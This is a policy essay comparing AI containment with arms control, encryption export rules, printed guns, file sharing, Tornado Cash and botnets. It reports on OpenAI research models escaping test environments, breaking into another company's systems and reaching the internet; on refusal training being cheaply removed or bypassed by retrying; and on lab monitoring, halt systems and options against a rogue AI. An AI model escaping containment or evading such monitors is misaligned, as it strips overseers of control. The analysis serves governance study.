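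Coe and Vaynman find this problem in negotiations between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be certain that Germany remained weaker. Coe and Vaynman also argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 war because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had something to hide. The inspections therefore never convinced other countries that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the war in 2003.

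Iraq feared what inspections would reveal, even though nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all have narrow military roles and inspecting them should reveal little. This complicates the explanation for nuclear inspections. The danger depends on who receives the information as well as on the technology, and a search for hidden weapons can take inspectors to many places unrelated to the weapons.

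### Weak points in the evidence

The groups in Vaynman and Volpe's study are small. The group with the best prospects for arms control has only two episodes, and both come mainly from the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union in rockets and space.

Some of the scoring is also open to argument. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology received identical scores. Both have military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, and both are niche in the armed forces and widespread in the economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemicals in the group where agreements are possible and biotechnology in the group where they should fail. They argue that during negotiations the chemical industry was mature, used to government inspectors and willing to be persuaded, while biotechnology companies had more secrets to protect and fought inspections. That account is plausible, but it uses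 evidence from the negotiations to choose the category that is supposed to predict their outcome.

Motor vehicles are an even weaker case. Nobody seems to have tried to negotiate a ban on military pickup trucks, so there may be no agreement simply because nobody wanted one. Vaynman and Volpe still count the lack of an agreement as strong support for their theory. Without motor vehicles and biotechnology, the worst group contains only drones, cyber weapons and space technology.

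Vaynman and Volpe were more cautious about components and production equipment, which they left out of the study. As a check, they scored a dozen of these excluded technologies and rated most of them, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, as hard to distinguish and widespread. States had made no agreements to limit them, which appears to support the theory. But Vaynman and Volpe decided that counting them would exaggerate the effect of technology because states had little to gain from limiting them, a reason that could also apply to pickup trucks.

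As a result, the study does not test controls on computer chips. Its explanation for failed treaties also may not apply to export controls, because a government can block chip sales to a rival without the rival agreeing to an inspection.

Politics can also explain things that slow changes in technology cannot. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that the question of whether adversaries want to negotiate comes before how to verify an agreement. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and links them to political upheaval inside rival states. A government that has long expected a rival to cheat may risk a deal with strong inspections if a change of leadership makes it less sure. American officials were debating whether the new Soviet leaders were likely to cheat when they negotiated the 1987 missile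 treaty.

Vaynman and Volpe set politics aside to ask what difference technology makes when other things are equal. They do not claim that technology determines the outcome. Their study supports the more modest conclusion that some technologies make a treaty much harder to verify for governments that already want one.

### What this implies for AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect that attempts to limit military AI by treaty will fail. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike, and any differences will be in their code, so inspectors would need access to their inner workings. Armed forces and businesses will also use AI for so many things that states will fear inspections would reveal far more than the treaty covers.

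One proposal is for states to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. The missile agreements of the 1970s did something like this for satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of verification, which many people read as a ban on attacking spy satellites, but the promise did not limit who could own anti-satellite weapons. States don't need to inspect what a rival has under such a rule, but they can respond only after someone has broken it, when the damage may already be done.

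Rules about behaviour also have a poor record in wartime. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) finds that complete bans have generally held up better than rules that allow a weapon but restrict its use. Germany and Britain both began the Second World War by avoiding attacks on each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. Everyone could see the violations, but that did not stop the escalation.

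Lamberth and Scharre agree that a ban on all military AI is unrealistic, but think some narrower limits could work. A state could pass a software inspection and then install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Continuous monitoring might catch the change, though it would be more intrusive and would need better technology. States could instead limit something visible. For example, states worried about swarms of small drones that choose their own targets could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they ran. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, not only those with nuclear warheads.

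The drone ban would still be hard to enforce, because someone can arm a civilian drone with a few modifications. Lamberth and Scharre also suggest restricting the computing hardware that AI needs. Inspectors could count chips without reading any code, although a rival could learn something about a country's computing power even from a count.

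## Is software harder to contain than a material?

Vaynman and Volpe's study includes only one purely digital technology, so it cannot settle whether digital form itself makes control harder. Other writers have argued that it does, mostly by comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

### A credit card and a cloud account

Koonin, a physicist who was once a senior official at the US Department of Energy, ranks nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI by how easily outsiders could detect someone developing them. Nuclear weapons are the easiest, because they need large plants and leave traces in the air and the ground. Biological weapons come next. A good laboratory may be enough to make one, but a DNA supplier might recognise a dangerous sequence, a large trial would need human or animal subjects, and a state might vaccinate its own people before an attack. AI is the hardest. Koonin thinks an AI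 project offers no clues of this kind, and that a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account" to rent computers online. (He also denies that training a model leaves a detectable footprint, which is a question about hardware.)

Versions of this argument predate today's chatbots. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) responded to Bill Joy's proposal that humanity give up its most dangerous technologies. McGinnis wrote that a nuclear bomb depends on relatively few technologies and a lot of infrastructure, whereas human-level AI had many possible routes, which researchers could work on in a garage. He doubted that a government could enforce a ban on AI research even against its own residents.

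Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, wrote that the people working on an AI project can be scattered around the world. His example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code to which contributors had made more than 18,000 changes by April 2015. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes, and the profiles that gave a location listed Switzerland, France, the United States and India. Contributors did not have to work for the same organisation or give their real names. By contrast, regulators of power stations or chemical plants rarely have trouble finding out who is responsible and where they are.

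In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the UN Secretary-General both suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), of the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, disagreed in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear bomb without special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. They expected AI to be "difficult, if not impossible, to contain" because it is not physical, and harder still to contain as more developers published their models. They preferred something like the US system for approving new medicines, which regulates products as they go on sale.

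### Four claims inside the argument

These writers rely on four claims: copying software is almost free, the knowledge needed to build it is public, a small team can build it, and nobody can recall a file once it has been released.

The first claim is true, although Koonin exaggerates when he writes that people can copy a model's weights "in seconds". Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a 140-gigabyte file takes about 19 minutes to send, and a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes about four and a half hours. Both are still much easier to move than a centrifuge.

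Published knowledge is a weaker reason to think software is harder to contain, because knowledge about physical technologies is published too. Textbooks explain how to enrich uranium, and scientific journals have printed the genetic sequence of smallpox. Containment depends on how much a person needs besides knowledge. Someone who understands an encryption method can write a working program in an afternoon, but training a leading AI model also takes an enormous number of chips.

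That also weakens the claim about small teams. Scherer expected large companies to make the most important advances because they could afford the people and the computing power. Google had recently paid $500 million for DeepMind, an AI company. So far he has been right about the leading models, and McGinnis's picture of development in a garage has mostly been wrong. AI development is still more dispersed than nuclear work. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that companies around the world built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. Small teams can still modify and run a model after a company publishes it.

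The fourth claim is therefore the most important. Encryption is a good test of it because the US government spent most of the 1990s trying to keep encryption software inside the country.

### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A snooper without the key can try every possible one, so the protection depends partly on how many there are:

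**number of possible keys = 2^(key length in bits)**

There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every possible key would take 12 seconds for 40-bit keys, about nine days for 56-bit keys, and more than a hundred billion billion years for 128-bit keys.

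The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. From 1992, officials made it easy to export mass-market software with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Other people put it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, and by then PGP had users worldwide.

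The rules also controlled the same text on disk but not on paper. In 1994 officials told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a textbook containing the source code of several encryption programs but needed a licence to export the code on a floppy disk. PGP's supporters took advantage of this. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the software from them.

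Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is a way of expressing ideas and that the government could not require him to get permission to publish it. A federal judge agreed, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 1999 by two votes to one.

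The White House announced in September 1999 that it would relax the rules, and the main changes took effect in January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell ordinary products with keys of any length to customers in almost every country. People could post source code online as long as they told the government where to find it.

### Why the government gave up

PGP had spread abroad by 1991, but the US government kept its main restrictions on exporting encryption for more than eight years after that, so copying alone does not explain why it eventually relaxed them. During those years a determined foreigner could easily get strong encryption, but most foreigners used whatever came with their browser, and Netscape and Microsoft obeyed the law. Export controls were therefore fairly effective at keeping strong encryption out of the products most people used, even though they failed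 to deny it to people who went looking for it.

Foreign suppliers made the partial success of US export controls on encryption less useful and more expensive. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. American companies complained that they were losing sales to these rivals while the growth of online shopping was increasing demand. By then more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls.

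The courts' influence is harder to judge. The announcement came four months after Bernstein's victory, which suggests a connection, but the bill was moving through Congress in the same year. Two weeks after the announcement, the appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the new rules arrived before that panel could decide.

Commerce and foreign competition probably did the most to end the controls on encryption. The same pressures could have ended controls on a machine tool that other countries also made, but they were stronger for encryption because it is information. A foreign company could compete with published mathematics and some programmers, without any scarce material.

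The weak export versions were also hard to recall. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites into falling back on export-grade encryption from the 1990s. More than a third of websites with trusted security certificates still accepted this encryption.

### A pistol in a file

Encryption was software from the start. Guns were physical products that governments had long regulated, and they then became available as designs that people could copy.

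In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation run by a law student called Cody Wilson, published the files for a single-shot pistol. A 3D printer could make almost all its parts, and the firing pin was a nail from a hardware shop. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told Wilson to take them down while it considered whether he had exported arms without a licence. He complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

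Wilson sued, and in 2018 the government settled and agreed to let him publish. Several states sued to block the settlement. In 2020 the government moved most non-military guns from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's export rules. Those rules normally exempt published information, but Commerce made an exception for certain gun files. Anyone posting a file online needs a licence if a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool could use it, more or less as it stands, to make a gun or its frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun. A technical drawing in a book is still exempt, much as the encryption textbook was.

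Some places go further. In 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who are not licensed to make guns. New South Wales, Australia, prohibits possessing the files without permission.

Gun laws traditionally relied on factories and dealers that kept records, and a gun printed from a digital file bypasses both. But the owner of the file still has to make the gun and find ammunition, which many countries restrict. Police can also seize the finished weapon. Designers have worked around some of these obstacles, for example with a semi-automatic gun that uses no parts restricted under European law. Even so, regulators can still look for physical items after the design has spread. Encryption software involves no later physical step, because the file is the finished product. An AI model falls between the two, since a copy of the weights is useless without chips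 to run it.

### What an open release gives away

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes all these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). People can download copies, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody else monitors.

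The developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, and the released weights include the effects of this training. But anyone who has the weights can undo it with a little more training, which Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and cheap. Sometimes users can get past refusals without retraining the model. When AISI tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

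Open release also has advantages. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to an outside company, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that nobody can recall a released model but still reject a simple choice between open and closed. A regulator that blocked every open release would give up these benefits and would have to act before anyone had seen how people used each model.

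### Three months behind, or six

If dangerous abilities appear first in closed models, regulators and security teams have some time to prepare before an open model catches up. Several groups have tried to measure this delay.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models' scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, which matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In *Open-weight models*, the American research group Epoch AI gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026.

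Open models are further behind at hacking. In October 2026, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI had earlier tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

All these figures depend on the choice of tests and are measured from the day a closed model went on sale. Companies may have had the same abilities in private for some time before that. A model six months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The fixes were already visible because Firefox's developers publish their code.

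### Eighteen days in June

The United States has tried twice to control the export of weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted published weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this exemption for leaving most open AI development outside the controls. The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, since foreigners could already download something better. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the rule, days before companies had to comply.

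The second attempt targeted one company. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent it a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to that model or a related one, Claude Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Citing a Reuters story, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reported that Commerce was worried that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

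Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On 30 June, Commerce told the company it no longer needed a licence, ending what *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) called an 18-day standoff.

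The order shows how much control a government can have over software while one company holds the only copies. A letter was enough to cut off users worldwide, which would be hard to do with a physical product customers already had at home. The control was also crude, because it could not separate foreigners from Americans.

The advantage did not last long. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, less than five months after the order, and the model scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index. By that measure, anyone in the world could then download a better model than the one the US government had tried to keep from all foreigners. The index does not measure usefulness for espionage, and Fable 5 may still be better at some of the things that worried Commerce. But the order was to an American company and had no effect on what a Chinese developer published.

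By August, some US officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. They accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. More than 230 companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter opposing broad restrictions, Lawfare reported. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that by September Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had put none of these developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. As with encryption, foreign suppliers made control less effective and American companies campaigned against it.

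### Keeping the file at home

A developer can decline to publish a model's weights and guard them, but sharing them even with selected outsiders is risky. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Weights can also be stolen. In a 2024 report, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They thought protecting weights from the most capable states would require security measures that did not yet exist.

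The large size of an AI model's weights helps the defender a little. If a company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that store its weights to 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than 18 days to send out a two-terabyte file, and someone might notice in that time. Anthropic began using limits of this kind in 2025. They would do little to protect an encryption program like PGP, which is small enough for a thief to send out in under a minute.

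Good security protects a model's weights but not necessarily its capabilities. A rival without access to the weights can still use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another. According to Zhou, Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill its Claude models in October 2026 and responded with measures that included stopping users from altering the record of a conversation. Rivals can also make the same advances themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, regard export controls in general as a way to gain time before competitors catch up, and think governments should plan how to use that time.

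The law can also reach people who distribute or use a model. Koonin doubts that the development of AI can be stopped worldwide, but he considers it feasible for a country to regulate how people within its borders use AI to hire staff, approve loans or diagnose patients. Most people who use large open-weight models rely on a company to run them, because the necessary chips are expensive. Such a company has an address and customer records. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for the government to drop export controls that do not work, argues that the companies that host models are often in the best position to act. Other proposals would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

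An article in Tech Policy Press argues for regulating developers instead of banning open models. It says developers of open models should have to reduce foreseeable risks, just as developers of closed models should. Developers of open models have to do most of that work before release.

In the United States, such rules might end up in court, as the encryption rules did. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends designing any licensing system as if they might. In the encryption case, Bernstein could argue that programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas. Nobody reads model weights for that purpose, so a judge might treat them differently.

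Rules for developers and hosting companies would still not cover a person who has already downloaded a model and runs it on their own chips. The police would probably not find out until that person had used the model to commit a crime.

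## Can a running digital system be monitored and shut down?

Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, but one that runs only on its developer's servers may be easier to monitor and shut down than almost any physical product. Every request goes to a machine the developer controls, so the developer can record who sent it, what they asked for and what answer they received, and can search those records months later. A company that sells hammers doesn't know what its customers do with them. The developer can also shut the model down easily, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

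These advantages belong to the operator, though. A regulator sees the records only if the operator chooses to share them or is legally required to, and even a complete record is of little use if nobody notices the important part.

### Twelve years of airbags

Recalls of physical products are slow even when nobody wants to keep the product. The Japanese company Takata supplied airbags to many large carmakers. Heat and moisture could break down the chemical that inflated them, and the metal inflator might then explode in a crash and throw fragments at the people in the car. Exploding inflators have killed 28 people in the United States and injured about 400, according to Dealership Guy, a news service for the car trade.

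The US road safety agency, NHTSA, judges a recall by its completion rate, the percentage of affected vehicles or parts that carmakers have repaired. The completion rate for Takata airbags rose slowly while the recall kept growing.

| Date | Fixed | Still to fix | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Under 0.5 million cars | About 7.5 million cars | 6% |
| November 2017 | 18 million inflators | 25 million inflators | 42% |
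| January 2020 | 36 million airbags | 15.9 million airbags | 69% |
| 2026 | Over 35 million vehicles, including scrapped ones | 4.8 million vehicles | About 88% |

The 2014 figures come from Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014), the 2017 figures from Claims Journal's *Unrepaired Takata Airbags Remain in Two-Thirds of U.S. Vehicles* (2017) and the 2020 figures from Axios (2020). The last row uses Dealership Guy's numbers.

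Each repair requires a new part, a mechanic and an owner who brings the car in. Carmakers could not replace tens of millions of inflators at once, so NHTSA had them start with the riskiest. By 2020 many of the remaining cars were old and had changed hands, which made their owners hard to find. Two years before the latest count, 6 million vehicles still needed repairs. The total has since fallen by about 600,000 a year, and at that pace the remaining repairs would take another eight years.

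### A fleet that left the freeway in a day

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in American cities. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* points out that the order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

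Waymo's cars are as physical as the ones with Takata airbags, but one company dispatches all of them. Waymo therefore had no owners to trace, and it could rule out freeways while city rides continued. By the end of November, it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Fixing the cars takes longer than stopping them. California will keep its ban until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems, ABC News reports.

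Some products that people buy outright can also be disabled remotely. In 2022 Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that some travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the machines had been locked remotely.

A connection to every machine can also stop them all by accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days.

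### Napster's index

How quickly anyone can stop a system depends mainly on how its parts connect and which parts it cannot work without. The record industry learned this when it tried to stop people from sharing music online.

Napster, a free service launched in 1999, let people copy songs directly from each other's computers. Its servers held an index of which users had which songs. When someone searched for a song, the servers supplied the address of a computer to copy it from. By early 2001, about 26 million people were using Napster.

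The record companies sued, and a federal court ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs. In July 2001 Napster turned off file transfers while it worked on its filter. It said the filter could block 99.4% of the songs the companies had identified, but the judge would not let the service restart until it blocked all of them, and it never restarted in its original form. The songs were still on millions of hard drives, but users could no longer find them through Napster.

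Later file-sharing programs had no central index. In 2003 a judge found that if the companies behind two of them, Grokster and Morpheus, closed and switched off all their computers, users could go on sharing files with little or no interruption.

BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in the month Napster went offline, splits a file into small pieces. A user starts with a short description of the file, which includes a digital fingerprint of each piece. The user's computer finds other computers that have pieces, downloads different pieces from different machines and checks each one against its fingerprint, while passing on the pieces it already has. At first a server called a tracker kept the list of participants. Since 2005 the users' computers have been able to keep that list themselves, each holding a small part of it.

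The authorities could still act against websites that helped people find files. Swedish police seized the servers of the best-known one, The Pirate Bay, in May 2006, but the site was back online within three days. A Swedish court sentenced four men to prison over the site in 2009, but it stayed online.

BitTorrent is easy to monitor. Computers must show each other their internet addresses to swap pieces of a file, so investigators working for copyright owners joined in, recorded the addresses and used them to sue thousands of people. An outsider can often see more activity on BitTorrent than on a company's private servers. But cutting off one user has almost no effect on the others.

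### Programs that nobody can change

Tornado Cash is harder still to stop, because even its developers cannot alter its main programs. These programs are stored on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a record of transactions copied on thousands of computers around the world. A program stored there runs whenever someone sends it a payment or an instruction.

Payments on Ethereum are public, but a program called Tornado Cash hides where they came from. A user pays a standard amount into a pool with other people's deposits and keeps a secret code. Later, from a new account, the user sends the program a mathematical proof that they know the code for one of the deposits, and the program pays out. The proof does not reveal which deposit was theirs. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove these pools.

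The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022, making it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million of stolen money through it. The project's website went down, and deposits fell by 68% over the next month, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Like the export rules on encryption, the sanctions deterred many ordinary users but could not stop determined ones.

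The programs themselves kept running. Ethereum adds a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and many of the companies that help assemble the blocks began leaving out transactions with Tornado Cash. By one count, 79% of new blocks on one day in November 2022 came through services that did this. A user whose transaction they left out only had to wait for a block from someone else:

**average wait = 12 seconds ÷ share of blocks that accept the transaction**

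A transaction that 21% of blocks accept waits about 57 seconds on average, and if only 1% accepted it, the average wait would be 20 minutes. Persuading most of the people who run a distributed system to cooperate may therefore achieve very little, because the few who refuse can keep it running.

Six users of Tornado Cash challenged the sanctions, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The law the Treasury had used allows it to block "property" in which foreigners have an interest. The court reasoned that owning something means being able to stop others from using it. Nobody could stop anyone, including the North Koreans, from using the unchangeable programs, so the court concluded that they were not property and the Treasury could not sanction them. The judges acknowledged that this left a gap, but said it was up to Congress to fill it.

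The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the next month a federal judge in Texas barred it from reimposing them. In May 2024, a Dutch court had sentenced one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but it could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. These cases may discourage other programmers from building something similar, but they did not affect the programs, which would keep running without their developers.

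### Uninstalling Emotet

Criminals also spread software across other people's machines, but they often control it from a central point, which police can exploit. A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected to control them remotely. One of the largest, Emotet, infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. Its operators sold access to other criminals, who used it to steal bank details or lock files for ransom.

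The infected computers regularly contacted Emotet's servers for instructions. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over several hundred of these servers. They then used the botnet's update system to send the infected computers a file that was set to delete Emotet on 25 April. Most owners probably never knew that their computers had been infected or that the police had fixed them. Carmakers had to persuade each owner to bring the car to a garage.

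The police did not arrest everyone behind Emotet, and it came back that November, when criminals used another botnet to install it on new machines. Its central servers had made the existing copies easy to remove, but controlling those servers could not stop people who still had the code from starting again.

### Thirty-five seconds

An AI laboratory that trains models on its own machines is centralised, as Napster was, so it can shut the models down. OpenAI had several reasons to do so in 2026. In July, models it was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and extended its monitoring.

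This monitoring is much more detailed than any factory inspection could be. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detector programs that check a model's internal activity for every word or piece of a word it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the whole sequence of actions. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

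On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) notes that this was the company's second training pause in less than three months.

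OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the company's own account of the pause, which lasted until 1 October, and of the controls it has added. One of them, a system called Control Room, can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers every job on the company's research machines that runs a model.

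According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's halt acts on the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. That software checks whether a job still has permission to run, but it stores the answer for a short time, which delays the halt. If Control Room breaks down, the most capable research models stop too, so a breakdown would interrupt some research but would not leave those models running with no way to stop them.

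The 35 seconds cover only the last part of a response:

**time from problem to halt = time to notice + time to decide + time to stop**

In September, OpenAI took up to 15 minutes to notice the problem, and another three minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. Even with Control Room, the halt would probably have come about 19 minutes after the problem began. In the most obvious case, when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the work is supposed to pause automatically. But an automatic shutdown failed in September, and less clear-cut cases have to wait for people to decide.

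A system can also do a lot in the 35 seconds between the order to halt and the halt itself. OpenAI has used 10,000 copies of a model together on a single mathematical problem. If each copy wrote 50 words a second, they would produce 17.5 million words in that time. Nearly all of that would be harmless, but a single command can be enough to delete a database, and stopping the copies would not restore it.

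OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart, and outsiders mostly had to take its word for both. Outside reviewers have found gaps in how AI laboratories monitor their own models. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments, and that the state is asking a court to order safeguards. A pause across rival companies would need much more outside checking than one company's decision to stop its own machines.

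### If the model is running somewhere else

Control Room works only on OpenAI's machines. It could not stop a copy of a model that had escaped and was running on other people's computers. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, considered what a government could do about an AI that had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. He chose three options that one country could in principle carry out quickly and alone:

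- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics over a very large area. It would also damage the power grids and hospitals that people depend on, and another nuclear state might respond as if it were under attack.
- **Shutting down the internet.** The internet has so many cables and alternative routes that a complete shutdown is close to impossible, as 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, explains in its account of the paper. Even a partial one would interrupt payments, deliveries and emergency communications.
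- **Sending another AI after it.** A specialised AI might hunt down the first one or compete with it for computers. But it would have to spread through the same networks, and its makers would need to be sure they could control it.

None of the three would be reliable, and all could do enormous damage to people who had nothing to do with the AI, according to a summary of Vermeer's findings in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025).

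Vermeer looked for options that were fast and needed nobody else's agreement, so his results have little bearing on slower, cooperative ones. Police needed help from several countries to remove the Emotet botnet, and they did it without breaking the internet. An escaped AI might also be easier to contain than a botnet, because a copy of a leading model needs dozens of specialised chips. Most copies would therefore have to run in data centres, where the owners could cut the power. The owners would have to find the copies first, and an AI that could break into a data centre might be good at hiding there. Vermeer's assessment is a strong reason to have a working off switch before a model escapes, since governments have no good substitute for one afterwards.

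### What a partial halt achieves

Software on one operator's servers is much easier to halt than a physical product that people have taken home. A fleet of vehicles with one dispatcher is also much easier to halt, even though the vehicles are physical. Software on other people's computers can also be quicker to remove than an airbag, provided the computers are online and are controlled by a server that the police can seize.

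Software that runs on many independent machines without a central server is harder to take out of use than the defective airbags were, and so are downloaded model weights. One reason is that removing only some of the copies achieves much less. Each defective airbag that a mechanic replaces is gone for good, and the ones still on the road do not multiply. But if police deleted 99% of a million copies of a program, the remaining 10,000 would need only seven doublings to pass a million again.

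A central halt has a different weakness in that the operator can undo it. Nobody will reinstall the old airbags, but OpenAI resumed training as soon as it decided it was ready. A government that wanted such a halt to last would need a way to tell whether the machines were running again.

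## Can inspectors find and measure the hardware that AI needs?

An outsider who wants to know whether an AI laboratory has stopped training has to look at its machines. The leading projects are big enough to detect, although Koonin doubts that looking would help because he thinks training a model leaves no detectable footprint. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and others, mentions an AI supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Its servers would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Companies put machines like this in buildings that can cover several football pitches and cost up to several billion dollars.

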